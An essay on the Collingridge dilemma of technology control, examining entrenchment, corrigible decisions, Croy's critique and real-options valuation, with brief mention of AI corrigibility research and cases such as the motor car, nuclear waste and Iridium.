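# Can society keep control of technology by keeping it correctable?

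## The dilemma of control and the proposal to keep technology correctable

The dilemma of control, often called the Collingridge dilemma, is that people can change a technology most easily while it is new, when they know little about the harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is in wide use and hard to change. David Collingridge, who worked in the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Britain, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Writers on technology policy have cited the dilemma ever since, but *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) criticizes them for paying less attention to the rest of his work. Most of that work concerns how to live with the dilemma. Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies, and decisions about technologies, that are easy to correct when they turn out to be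 mistaken.

### Too little knowledge, then too little power

Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can change the technology to prevent them. These two conditions tend to hold at different times. Early on, people may well suspect a harm, but they do not know enough about it to justify restricting the technology. Later they do, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

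Croy (1996) set out the argument formally in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them as they appear. Prediction fails because early predictions are unreliable, and reaction fails because the technology has become rigid by then. Collingridge called the two branches the "prediction horn" and the "control horn".

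Society needs knowledge to solve the early problem and power to solve the late one. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this knowledge as an understanding of what the risks are, which activities affect them and through what causal mechanism. The power is a mixture of technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A government can have much of one and little of the other. Parson also warns against reading the dilemma too strictly, since in its starkest form it implies that nobody can ever control a technology's risks. Industrial democracies have disproved this over the past few decades by greatly reducing several kinds of pollution that they once seemed unable to stop. Parson still finds tension between knowledge and control in many cases, though its severity varies.

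### The motor car in 1908 and afterwards

Collingridge illustrates the dilemma with the motor car. In 1908, he argued, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the changes in social life that followed. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but few were easy to undo.

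Records from the period largely support him. Hansard (1908), the official report of debates in the British Parliament, shows that much was still open to change. On 20 July a member of the House of Commons asked the government to consider warning manufacturers that it would soon refuse to register any car capable of more than twenty miles an hour. Another member, Harold Cox, asked about banning motor vehicles from the public highway if they could exceed fifteen miles an hour on level ground. A government today would find it very hard to propose either measure.

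Apart from speed, they worried about dust. A Royal Commission had examined the motor car two years earlier, and a speaker in the Lords debate of 29 July 1908 (Hansard, 1908) reported its view that dust was beyond doubt a nuisance to people living beside the roads. The Commission thought dust could be reduced by altering the structure of the car, treating the road surface, or regulating speed. According to The Spectator (1906), its main recommendations included spending the taxes on motor cars on improving the roads, and letting local authorities impose a limit of twelve miles an hour in built-up places and on hazardous bends and hills.

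People at the time did worry about city air, but they blamed horses. American Heritage's *Urban Pollution Many Long Years Ago* describes writers at the start of the twentieth century who held horses responsible for foul smells, noise and unhealthy air, and who demanded their removal from American cities. New York had 120,000 horses. Someone who cared about clean air in 1908 had good reason to welcome the car. People in 1908 knew that cars caused harm and were ready to regulate it, but the harms they recognized were not the ones that later mattered most.

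*Traffic in Towns*, a 1963 report to the British Minister of Transport, counted 6.6 million cars among 16.4 million families and forecast more than four times as many cars by 2010 as in 1962. It described the motor age as "still at a comparatively early stage". Judged by the number of cars still to come, 1963 was early, but it was already late for anyone who wanted a city without cars. This complicates the dilemma, which depends on a contrast between early and late. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) notes that Collingridge was not very specific about what either word meant.

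### How a technology becomes entrenched

Collingridge calls what happened between those dates entrenchment. Other technologies, investments and habits come to depend on a technology, so changing it means changing them too. The car shows how this builds up.

At first, only a few enthusiasts own cars and drive them on roads built for horses. If the government bans cars, the owners lose what they paid for them, and almost nobody else has to change anything.

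Then manufacturers learn to make the technology cheaply. *Locked into the car* (2018), a chapter from the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), describes how makers of petrol cars drew ahead of their electric and steam rivals through interchangeable components, mass production, low prices and very effective marketing. As the rivals fade, it becomes harder for a society to turn back to them.

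People next build filling stations, repair shops, refineries, surfaced roads and parking places, all designed around the existing car and useful only if it stays. A new fuel then needs new pumps and refineries as well as a new engine, and the owners of the old pumps and refineries have a reason to object. The Royal Commission's plan to spend motor taxes on the roads was a sensible way to deal with dust, but it probably also helped tie the country more closely to the car.

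People also adjust their daily lives to a technology, for example by taking jobs and houses that they can reach only by driving. ACOLA describes how social norms and the car industry shaped each other, with effects ranging from greater personal freedom to congestion and sedentary living. Changing a technology late is therefore disruptive as well as expensive. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that users resist change when they have grown accustomed to a technology and built social practices around it.

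The dilemma is also political. Parson notes that the benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and concrete and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread thinly over everyone. Those who gain know who they are and can organise, so the technology already has political supporters by the time regulators act.

Forecasts can make a technology even harder to change. Genus and Stirling explain what Collingridge called the "hedging circle" in electricity supply. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume generous growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so the forecast looks correct and the planners build again. Each time, the existing system looks safer than a decentralised one or an investment in efficiency. A road planner who builds for four times as many cars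 could easily end up in the same circle.

All of these steps can happen without anybody acting in bad faith or even making a decision about the technology as a whole. Together they raise the control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once a decision has proved mistaken. Meanwhile the error cost, the loss that the mistake causes until somebody corrects it, keeps growing.

### Deciding without knowing what could happen

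Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to solve the dilemma by predicting a new technology's effects better. His reason is based on a distinction from decision theory, the formal study of choice.

In a decision under risk, the chooser can list everything that might happen and knows how probable each outcome is. The standard advice is then to pick the action with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σ p(s) × v(a, s)

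Here *a* is an action, *s* is a possible state of the world, *p(s)* is the probability of that state, and *v(a, s)* is the value of taking the action if that state occurs. The chooser multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results. An insurer prices a car policy in roughly this way.

Sometimes the chooser can list the states but has no reliable probabilities for them. Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief to be revised as evidence comes in, would use their best estimates. This does not help in a decision under ignorance, because the list itself is incomplete. Even a careful official in 1908 who estimated the probabilities of dust, damaged roads and collisions would have left leaded petrol off the list. Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British organisation, gives two chemical examples: CFCs, once common in refrigerators and aerosols, and PCBs,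 once common in electrical equipment. When these came into use, scientists had not identified all the ways they could do damage, let alone how likely each one was.

Collingridge drew here on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can expose a theory's errors but never prove it true. Collingridge took the same view of decisions. He rejected what he called the justificationist model, in which a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it in advance, and he treated error as a normal part of choosing.

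How often people are this ignorant is open to dispute. Croy points out that Collingridge used the word in two ways: for an inability to list all future states of the world, and for the more ordinary inability to predict a technology's effects well enough to justify controlling it. Someone can be ignorant in the second sense but not the first. Parson notes that a new machine may harm people in an old way, by burning fuel or by leaving behind waste whose chemistry is well understood, and that even the most disruptive invention does not change the periodic table. Ignorance is therefore a matter of degree, and the fact that a technology is new does not determine how little people know about its effects.

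### Choosing what can be corrected

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two broad responses to the dilemma. One is to work harder at anticipating the futures to which a technology might lead. The other is to keep regulation flexible enough to change as people learn more. Collingridge chose the second and extended it from regulation to the technologies themselves. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, writes that Collingridge aimed to govern despite the dilemma, by finding and reducing "the roots of inflexibility".

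If people cannot foresee which decisions will prove mistaken, they should favour decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct cheaply. Collingridge called such decisions corrigible. He considered favouring them equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. An electricity supply made up of many small generating units meets all three criteria better than one that relies on a few very large plants. If the small units turn out badly, their owners can stop building them, having spent little on each. A large plant takes years to build and needs specialised infrastructure, and most of the money is spent before anyone learns whether it was a good idea.

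Large plants often produce more cheaply, so giving them up for flexibility means losing economies of scale. Collingridge accepted that flexibility is generally expensive. He worked out more detailed criteria for recognising a corrigible option. Croy's main objection is that nobody can apply these criteria without the foresight that Collingridge says people lack.

### Four meanings of "correctable"

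Writers use words such as "flexible", "adaptive" and "corrigible" for at least four different things, and evidence about one is often of little use in judging the others.

A flexible artefact is a physical object or piece of software, such as the modular electricity supply, that its owners can alter, extend or take apart without great expense. Flexibility has no effect unless somebody notices a problem and has the authority and the wish to act on it.

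How easily a decision can be corrected depends on the circumstances of the choice as much as on the technology. *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (Seth, 2019) describes a small example. Seth's team ran a voice-message service over ordinary mobile phones in rural India and paid users to teach others how to use it. Some users claimed to have trained people whose numbers they had taken from phone shops and spam databases, so the team switched to local volunteers. The switch did not require redesigning the phones, and few people yet depended on the payments. If the scheme had run across the whole country for ten years, the decision to pay users would have been much harder to reverse.

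In periodic review, officials re-examine a rule on a schedule, whether or not they have new evidence or change anything. Planned adaptation goes further by combining a commitment to re-evaluate with a systematic effort to produce the evidence. Even when a review changes the law, the technology may stay much as it was. For example, Parliament can rewrite a speed limit in one session, but the suburbs that people built because they had cars will still be where they are.

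The last meaning, machine corrigibility, comes from research on artificial intelligence, where "corrigibility" is a machine's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by those responsible for it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) sets out a software layer that designers could add to an agent built to maximise a numerical score, and supports the design with proofs and simulations. The layer concerns how the agent behaves when somebody tries to correct it, not whether anybody will try. A corrigible system can still be entrenched. If a hospital or a payment network cannot work without the system, the people in charge will be slow to order a shutdown, even if the system would comply at once. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) raises this sort of worry about AI in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise the undesirable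 consequences only after serious harm.

### What the evidence has to settle

Collingridge's proposal to keep technology flexible can preserve control only if people use that flexibility. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, a study of how to time ethical scrutiny of new technologies, de Jong (2025) finds that in practice people often just evaluate a technology periodically and change little afterwards.

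A second question is whether anyone can design a flexible technology without foresight. An engineer who leaves room for change has to decide where to leave it, which seems to require some idea of what may go wrong. If so, the proposal still depends on knowledge that is hard to get early on.

The remaining question is when correction comes too late. De Jong's example is a large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers and could undermine current security protocols. The danger lies in this ability, which the machine would still have however adaptable its makers made its design.

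## Can flexibility be chosen without foresight? The philosophical argument

Collingridge claimed that people can tell how easy a technology will be to correct without knowing what will go wrong with it. If so, a society that cannot foresee the harms of new technologies can still choose ones whose harms it will be able to stop. De Jong doubts this because engineers who design for flexibility need some idea of the problems that may arise. Croy made the same objection almost thirty years earlier, in much more detail.

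### The argument step by step

Collingridge set out his case in *The Social Control of Technology* and in a second book, *Critical Decision Making* (1982). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can prove in advance that a decision about a new technology is right.
2. Nobody can fall back on probabilities either, because the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.
3. Some decisions will therefore turn out to be mistaken, however carefully people make them.
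4. The damage a mistake does depends on how soon people find it and what it costs them to put it right.
5. People can judge how quickly and cheaply they could correct a system by examining the system itself, without predicting what will happen to it.
6. They should therefore prefer systems that are easy to correct.

The first premise applies Popper's view of scientific theories to decisions. Collingridge wanted people to treat a decision about technology as a guess and to keep testing it after acting on it. He called this monitoring and defined it, in a passage Croy quotes, as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error".

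The comparison with science is imperfect. A physicist whose theory fails has lost little but time, while a country that regrets building power stations is left with them. Trial and error suits technology only if mistakes can be corrected without much loss, which is rarely possible unless somebody has arranged for it. Popper saw the same difficulty in politics. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, explains that Popper preferred "piecemeal social engineering" to revolution, meaning that reformers should try a change in a limited part of society and learn from what happens. Collingridge also drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that officials have too little information, and too little capacity to process it, to plan everything in advance.

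An incomplete list of outcomes remains a problem for a Bayesian even if the chooser adds an entry for "something nobody has thought of". The chooser can base that entry's probability on how often past technologies have brought surprises, but calculating expected value also requires knowing how bad the outcome would be, and nobody can say that about an outcome nobody has imagined. Collingridge also complained, as do Genus and Stirling, that methods of this kind combine many sorts of doubt into a single figure, and that people who want a fully justified decision are then under pressure to forget the doubt.

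### What makes a mistake easy to correct

For Collingridge, how corrigible a decision is depends on the time and money people spend finding a mistake, the harm the mistake does, and the time and money they need to correct it. To tell these apart, suppose a city replaces its street lamps with brighter ones, and the light turns out to keep people awake.

The monitoring cost is what the city spends to detect a problem, for instance by surveying residents about their sleep. The response time is how long the city takes to notice the problem, agree on a remedy and carry it out. The error cost is the sleep people lose in the meantime. The control cost is the price of the remedy, such as fitting dimmers or new bulbs. Collingridge called a technology insensitive to error if people can find and remedy a mistake quickly and the mistake makes "little difference to the final pay-off" compared with the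 right choice. The lamps would be insensitive to error if the city could change every bulb within a month for a small sum, because it would end up almost as well off as if it had bought the right lamps first.

These quantities trade off against one another. A city that surveys its residents every month spends more on monitoring but finds the problem sooner. Lamps with replaceable bulbs are cheaper to fix than sealed ones, but they may cost more to buy. Collingridge acknowledged this when he wrote that controllability and corrigibility usually come with "high control costs". He probably meant the expense of keeping a system controllable. The phrase is confusing because he also used "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy, which is low in a system that is easy to control.

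Collingridge treated easy correction, easy control and open options as equivalent. They usually go together, but not always. A city that keeps its old lamps in a warehouse has kept an option open, yet it may need years to reinstall them. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also distinguished between correcting a particular error and controlling the direction in which a technology develops. A city could fix every fault in its lamps and still be unable to control whether its streets get brighter each decade.

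The word *flexible* is just as loose. *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* (2025) uses a distinction from van de Poel's later work. A caregiver who comes to care less about efficiency can adapt a device by turning off some of its automated features. A woman who at first dislikes tracking her grandmother with a wearable sensor may later use the same sensor to keep in touch, without altering it. A robust device keeps working when circumstances change. Robustness reduces the need for correction, but it does not make correction easier.

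### Judging a system without predicting its surroundings

The argument depends mostly on step 5. In *Critical Decision Making*, Collingridge imagined a controller steering a system through an environment. The controller receives signals about how the system is behaving and can change certain settings, each of which takes time to have an effect. The system's payoff depends on how it interacts with the environment, which the controller cannot predict. Somebody choosing between two systems therefore cannot compare their payoffs, but can compare what settings each one has, how fast the settings act and how much performance suffers before they do. Collingridge concluded that flexibility is "to be judged from the system itself".

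In the city's case, an engineer can tell which lamp has a dimmer without knowing anything about sleep, moths or road accidents. That is hard to dispute, but Croy denies that it is enough information to choose between the lamps.

### Croy's objections

Croy argues that the costs of correctability are hardest to measure when people have to decide how much of it to pay for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what the car would do to the air, nobody could work out the cost of monitoring air pollution, and they lacked the means to do it anyway. They also could not estimate the error cost, or even define it. A developer can spend only part of the budget on finding and correcting errors, and choosing how much takes at least a rough idea of what the money will buy. Collingridge valued the early days of a technology because people can still change it then, but such estimates are worst at that stage.

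Croy also rejects the advice to keep options open. Collingridge called time a "powerful closer of options", but in Croy's view every choice closes some options and opens others, and the number remaining is always practically infinite. A city that buys sealed lamps can no longer change the bulbs, but it can spend the money it saved on something else. People want a larger number of *desirable* options, which Croy suggests calling versatility, and they can identify those only if they can predict what they will want. Croy is right about counting options, but Collingridge would lose little by giving it up. He can ask instead what it would cost to abandon each system, and that question has an answer even if nobody can list the alternatives.

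His next objection is harder to answer. Inevitable mistakes may still be rare or trivial, in which case a society that has spent a great deal on making them easy to correct has wasted its money. Some goals also need speed. Croy mentions the race to the moon, the search for a cure for AIDS and the rush to be first in a market as cases where a less flexible approach can be at least as reasonable. Genus and Stirling, who are much more sympathetic to Collingridge, admit a similar tension over climate change, which seems to call for broad and urgent transformation. They argue that many small steps can add up to a radical change, but they do not think this removes the tension.

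Finally, Croy argues that total ignorance of the future gives no reason to prefer the corrigible option. People who knew nothing about the future might as well choose at random, or divide their money equally among the options they know of. If they have a reason to prefer the corrigible option, they must be able to predict something.

This argument is a little too hasty, because people can be ignorant of the world and still know a good deal about the machine. A driver on an unfamiliar road has reason to want brakes without knowing what is round the next bend. But the driver does know that roads have obstacles and that stopping usually helps. It wouldn't help in an aeroplane, which would crash if it stopped in mid-air. Whether a kind of flexibility is useful depends on the surroundings, and the driver relies on very general foresight about them.

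### What the chooser has to know

A simple inequality shows where Collingridge and Croy part company. Suppose that a flexible system costs *k* more than a rigid one, including any extra monitoring, and that the buyer pays this whatever happens. Each system has the same probability *p* of turning out to be a mistake, and a mistake does harm worth *h* a year until somebody corrects it. *T* is the response time in years and *C* is the control cost. On expected value, the flexible system is the better choice if:

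p × [h × (T_rigid − T_flexible) + (C_rigid − C_flexible)] > k

If there is a mistake, flexibility saves the amount in the square brackets, which is the harm it prevents by ending the mistake sooner plus the difference in the price of the remedy. Multiplying by *p* accounts for the chance that there will be no mistake.

An engineer can estimate *k*, and to some extent *T* and *C*, by examining the two systems. Collingridge had this kind of estimate in mind, and it is enough to show which system is more flexible. But Croy is right that it cannot show whether the flexibility is worth having, because *p* and *h* depend on the world outside the systems. Even *T* and *C* depend only partly on the system. If a chemical causes cancer thirty years after exposure, nobody will respond within five years, however easy the factory is to close. A dimmer lowers the control cost if the lamps are too bright,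 but does nothing if they flicker.

The inequality requires only a judgement about whether *p* is above a certain threshold, not the exact number that Collingridge would have objected to. If flexible lamps cost £10 more and would save £100 after a mistake, the city should buy them as long as the chance of a mistake is above 10%. Officials who cannot say whether the chance is 30% or 60% can still make this decision. If the lamps cost £50 more, the threshold rises to 50% and the same officials cannot decide. So people need very little foresight when flexibility costs little compared with what it would save after a mistake, and they need more as that cost rises.

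### Where the missing knowledge might come from

Collingridge partly answered this. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought that people might avoid big mistakes by knowing about similar decisions, even if they had no experience of the technology itself. A minister who has never seen a particular design of power station may still know how earlier projects of that size and cost turned out. Such knowledge gives a rough value for *p*, and getting it by studying past projects is easier than imagining how a new one will turn out.

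It is hard to decide which class a technology belongs to. Croy asks whether an electric car was a new technology in 1990. People could surely forecast its effects better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car, but Collingridge does not explain how to tell which technologies count as new. An official who classes the electric car with other cars will expect familiar problems, while one who classes it with new ways of storing energy will expect surprises. Past cases are also a better guide to how often surprises happen than to how bad the next one will be. Anyone who relies on them is still making a prediction, if only a statistical one, so this reply depends on accepting part of Croy's objection.

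Collingridge also advised people who do not know the control cost to prefer options with low fixed costs. This advice requires the least foresight of his proposals, since a city that has spent little on its lamps cannot lose much on them. But it limits only the investor's loss. A chemical that is cheap to make can still do serious harm to people who never bought it, and its low fixed cost does not reduce *h*.

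A commitment can also become hard to reverse before anyone has built much. *Reversible Experiments* (Bergen, 2015) examines American plans to bury highly radioactive waste deep underground. A committee recommended burial in 1957, and for years afterwards the government and the industry did little systematic work on alternatives. By 2011 the government had given up on Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only civil site still under consideration. Burial remained the favoured solution even though the country had no working civil repository. Bergen thinks that rules, institutional commitments and a strong attachment to containment had made burial hard to abandon, and that it looked like the only realistic choice partly because the alternatives had received so little money. He concedes that nobody can prove officials would have switched if a better method had existed.

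Croy makes a more modest proposal, that developers always include some corrigible options among the technologies they are working on, rather than make every technology corrigible. People who know very little have no good reason to back one path, so they should try a varied set and narrow it as they learn. Once experience has shown which dangers are real, they can point to those dangers to justify slow development and easy correction.

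Croy applied this to the teaching software of the 1990s. Some programs, called expert systems, made decisions in place of teachers, while decision support systems gave teachers information and left the decision to them. Croy thought decision support was easier to correct, because a human teacher can adapt to an unusual pupil and can sometimes learn from a single case. He wanted developers to pursue it as vigorously as expert systems, and to start monitoring early. To decide what to monitor, he began with values such as privacy, cooperation and equal opportunity, which a school can identify long before it knows how a program might damage them.

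Croy's version requires less knowledge than Collingridge's, since nobody has to work out in advance which option is best. However, early variety may not last. Steam, electric and petrol cars were all on sale in the early years of motoring, and people still came to depend on one of them. The proposal therefore works only if somebody keeps the corrigible option available after a rival begins to displace it.

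### Remedies that need preparation

Bergen offers a stricter standard than low cost. A technology is reversible, in his account, if people can stop developing and using it and can also undo its unwanted consequences. He describes four ways of undoing them, from best to worst:

- Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the surroundings recover largely by themselves.
- Reconstruction removes the source and actively rebuilds what it damaged.
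- Containment leaves the source in place but shields people from it.
- Compensation pays the victims if even containment is impossible.

Bergen adds that designers have to prepare for these remedies to be reasonably sure of having them later. Nuclear waste shows why this is difficult, because better containment makes it harder to switch to a better remedy. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, envisages that operators could retrieve buried waste for perhaps a century, though with growing difficulty as they seal and fill the tunnels. Engineers also set some of the waste in glass, which helps to keep it in place. Researchers are developing a process called partitioning and transmutation, which could in theory cut the hazardous life of the waste to between 500 and 1,000 years, but waste in glass is hard to treat this way.

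This supports de Jong's objection and makes it more precise. Everybody involved already knows that the waste is radioactive, but they don't know what remedies their successors will have. Designers who want to leave room for correction therefore need some foresight about future remedies as well as future harms, and Collingridge says little about this.

### Conditions for trying a technology on society

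Van de Poel tries to reduce how much foresight people need. He calls a technology experimental if people have only limited experience with it in actual use. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, was experimental when it came out, but a bridge of a familiar design is not. Introducing an experimental technology is an experiment on society whether or not anyone calls it one, so van de Poel asks what would make the experiment acceptable.

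His starting point is medical ethics. He went through three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule) and sorted their articles under four principles. He then adapted the results to technology. Informed consent, the best-known rule in medicine, did not transfer well. Often nobody can identify everyone whom a technology will affect, a single refusal could block a large public benefit, and the information that people would need in order to consent may not exist. Van de Poel ended up with sixteen conditions:

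| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks and benefits first; monitor the risks while respecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks as far as is reasonable; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; settle who is responsible for running, monitoring, changing and stopping the experiment |
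| Respect autonomy | Inform the people involved; obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies; give the people involved influence over the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be just | Spare vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, failing that, compensate for it |

Collingridge's flexibility is one of van de Poel's sixteen conditions. Most of the others concern what people do during the experiment, so people can meet them without a forecast. Van de Poel words some of them to avoid requiring one. For example, he asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit, because people cannot weigh risks and benefits they do not yet know. *Editors’ Overview*, which introduces a collection on experiments and new technologies, reports Schiaffonati's similar distinction between control that relies on anticipation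 and control that people exercise once a technology is in society.

Some of the conditions still need foresight. Nobody can contain a risk without some idea of how it might spread, or protect vulnerable people without knowing who they are. But this is mostly knowledge about people and their circumstances, which a government can often get before it knows much about the technology. Van de Poel does not say how much flexibility is enough. He treats the conditions as duties that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and as a framework for public debate, so he leaves Croy's question about how much to spend to that debate.

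### The assumptions behind the dilemma

Others think Collingridge made the problem look harder than it is. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions behind the dilemma. The first, about time, is that innovation moves in a line from science to technology to the market. The second, about knowledge, is that people need a factual prediction of consequences early on. The third, about power, is that someone outside the process, such as a politician, controls it.

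Liebert and Schmidt question all three. Much modern research, which they call technoscience, pursues practical purposes from the start, so citizens and researchers can discuss those purposes while funders are still setting the agenda, well before there are any consequences to predict. De Jong similarly recommends examining the promises people make about very new technologies, including who makes them and on what assumptions. Both approaches provide knowledge at a stage when Collingridge expected little of it. But a technology's purposes are a poor guide to its side effects. Lead pollution was not a purpose of the car, so even a thorough debate about the car's purposes would probably have missed it.

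They also warn that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies. The worry is reasonable, because people will come to depend on any technology that succeeds. It is a reason to reject a rule that forbids every rigid choice, but not a preference for flexibility that other reasons can outweigh. In *A forensics of wishing*, Nordmann makes the deeper objection that anyone who hopes to solve the dilemma already thinks of the future as something people can design. This applies more to forecasters than to Collingridge, who expected people to be wrong about the future and mainly wanted them to be able to change course.

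### Who gets to correct

Liebert and Schmidt remark in passing that Collingridge sometimes switches to the passive voice. This matters because one of his two conditions for avoiding harm, that "it must be possible to change the technology", does not specify who would change it. Genus and Stirling develop this into a serious criticism. Collingridge wanted to include people usually left out of decisions about technology, but he does not explain how to determine beforehand who counts as affected, how to involve them, or how to give them real influence when others are much more powerful.

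Collingridge knew that power can get in the way of correcting a technology. Genus and Stirling describe his account of what they call the "Kehoe" problem, in which a few experts dominate a field. Kehoe was the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and his findings came to determine a safe exposure limit that was wrong. Collingridge also blamed rules that keep important facts secret and the unequal funding of experts on different sides. All three problems lengthen the response time. Making engines simpler to convert would not have made the harm from leaded petrol easier to notice, so an engineer who estimates the response time from the machine alone will be too optimistic.

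He suggested that learning by trial and error needs interest groups that share power, "each having a veto". Vetoes make it harder for one group to push everyone into a bad commitment. But they also let a group that profits from a mistake stop others from correcting it, so how much vetoes help depends on whether people use them before or after the technology has spread.

Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how countries try to keep control of their AI systems, distinguishes two things that Collingridge tends to treat as one. "Authoritative corrigibility" means that evidence of a problem can reach a body with the power to require a correction. "Retained option value" means that a workable alternative still exists. A government may have full legal authority over a public service that runs on a company's cloud computers and still be unable to stop using them, because it would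 have to rewrite its software, move its data and retrain its staff. Tran also examined indicators from the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and found that they largely do not measure correction or feasible exit, so governments that wanted to follow Collingridge's advice today would have little data to guide them.

### How much foresight is enough

A British official who accepted Collingridge's advice in 1908 would not have had to foresee leaded petrol. It would have helped to know how earlier technologies of similar reach, such as the railways, had turned out. The official would also have needed to notice what was starting to depend on the car, mainly roads and fuel, and to measure things people already valued, such as their health, without waiting for a theory of how cars might damage them. All of this was possible at the time, and it would have justified cheap precautions,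 such as keeping health records for people who lived beside busy roads.

To justify an expensive measure, such as holding back petrol cars so that their rivals could survive, an official would have needed some idea of how much harm the car could do before anyone stopped it, and whether people could undo that harm afterwards. The official could not have learned this from the car's design, and would have found only a vague hint in the history of the railways. Collingridge's proposal therefore doesn't require predicting particular harms, but it does require a rough estimate of how large and lasting they could be, and the more flexibility costs, the better that estimate has to be.

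## Engineering calculations: what built-in flexibility costs and saves

When the Portuguese government built a road bridge across the mouth of the Tagus, it spent considerably more on steel and construction than the road alone required, so that a later government could add a deck for trains. Many years later, engineers used this spare strength to connect the bridge to the urban railway. If nobody had wanted the trains, the government would have wasted the extra money.

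Engineers call such a feature a real option. *Real Options by Spreadsheet* (de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006) explains that it gives its owner the right to do something later, without the obligation to do it. The term comes from finance, where an option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at an agreed price. Analysts price financial options using advanced mathematics and data on how much share prices fluctuate. Engineering projects such as bridges have no share price, which is probably one reason why few engineers adopted these methods. De Neufville and his co-authors proposed valuing real options with an ordinary spreadsheet instead, which partly answers Croy's question about how much to spend on flexibility.

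### How to price an option

The spreadsheet adds up the money a project earns and spends in each year of its life. Money that arrives later counts for less, because its owner could have invested it in the meantime. The total is the net present value:

NPV = Σ (revenue in year t − cost in year t) / (1 + r)^t

Here *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that the owner could get elsewhere. The engineer then works in three steps:

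1. Calculate the net present value of several fixed designs using the most likely forecast, and pick the best.
2. Replace the forecast with many simulated futures, some better and some worse, and calculate the value of the design in each. The results give an average and also show how bad or good things could get.
3. Add the option, with its cost and a rule for when the owner uses it, and run the simulation again.

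The option is worth the difference between the two averages. The engineer also compares the worst and best outcomes, since an owner may accept a lower average to avoid ruin.

### A garage with strong columns

De Neufville and his co-authors tried this on a multi-storey parking garage, which they modelled loosely on one at Bluewater, a shopping centre in England. They assumed that:

- drivers would want 750 spaces at first and about 1,700 by the twentieth year;
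- each occupied space would earn $10,000 a year, and each available space would cost $2,000 a year to run;
- the land would cost $3.6 million a year;
- each level would hold 200 cars, and building it would cost $16,000 a space near the ground and more higher up;
- the discount rate would be 12%.

The best design on this forecast has six levels and a net present value of $6.24 million. But demand could turn out up to 50% above or below the forecast and could also fluctuate from year to year. When the engineers simulated 2,000 possible futures, the average value of the six-level garage fell to $2.87 million. A five-level garage averaged slightly more, at $2.94 million.

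The average falls because a full garage cannot take more cars. In a year when drivers want exactly 1,200 spaces, the six-level garage earns $12 million and spends $6 million, leaving a surplus of $6 million. Now suppose demand is equally likely to be 600 or 1,800 spaces, so the average is still 1,200. The garage breaks even at 600, and at 1,800 it turns 600 drivers away, so its surplus is still only $6 million. The average surplus is therefore $3 million, half of what it would be if demand were always 1,200.

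For the third step, the engineers started with four levels and made the footings and columns strong enough to carry more. They assumed this would add 5% to the initial construction cost. The simulated owner added a level whenever demand had exceeded capacity for two years in a row.

| $ millions | Six levels, fixed | Four levels, strong columns |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investment | 22.74 | 14.48 |
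| Average net present value | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| Near-worst outcome | −24.68 | −12.62 |
| Near-best outcome | 13.78 | 14.80 |

De Neufville and colleagues put the value of the option at $2.25 million, the difference between the two averages. Comparing the flexible garage with the best fixed one, which has five levels, is fairer but lowers the figure only to $2.18 million. The result doesn't depend much on the 5% either. The strong columns add about $0.7 million to the cost of a four-level building, and they would have to cost about four times that before the five-level garage became the better choice.

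The case does favour flexibility, though, because the region was growing and the owner would probably need more levels eventually. The high discount rate also favours delaying spending. At 12%, a dollar spent in ten years counts as only 32 cents today.

### Satellites in stages

Demand was much less predictable for the satellite telephone companies of the 1990s. Motorola announced Iridium in 1990, and its 66 satellites went up in 1997 and 1998. The system cost $5.7 billion, and Iridium filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1999. In *Lifecycle Management*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), de Weck described the failure as commercial, since the technology worked quite well. Forecasters in 1991 had expected just under 40 million mobile phone subscribers in the United States by 2000, but there were about 120 million, and ground networks took most of the customers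 the satellite companies had hoped for.

A satellite network costs almost as much to run for a few customers as for many. De Weck calculated the cost per minute of calls for a system with an initial cost of $3 billion, yearly running costs of $300 million and a life of fifteen years. A minute cost 20 cents with three million subscribers but $12 with 50,000, which is closer to the number Iridium had after about a year.

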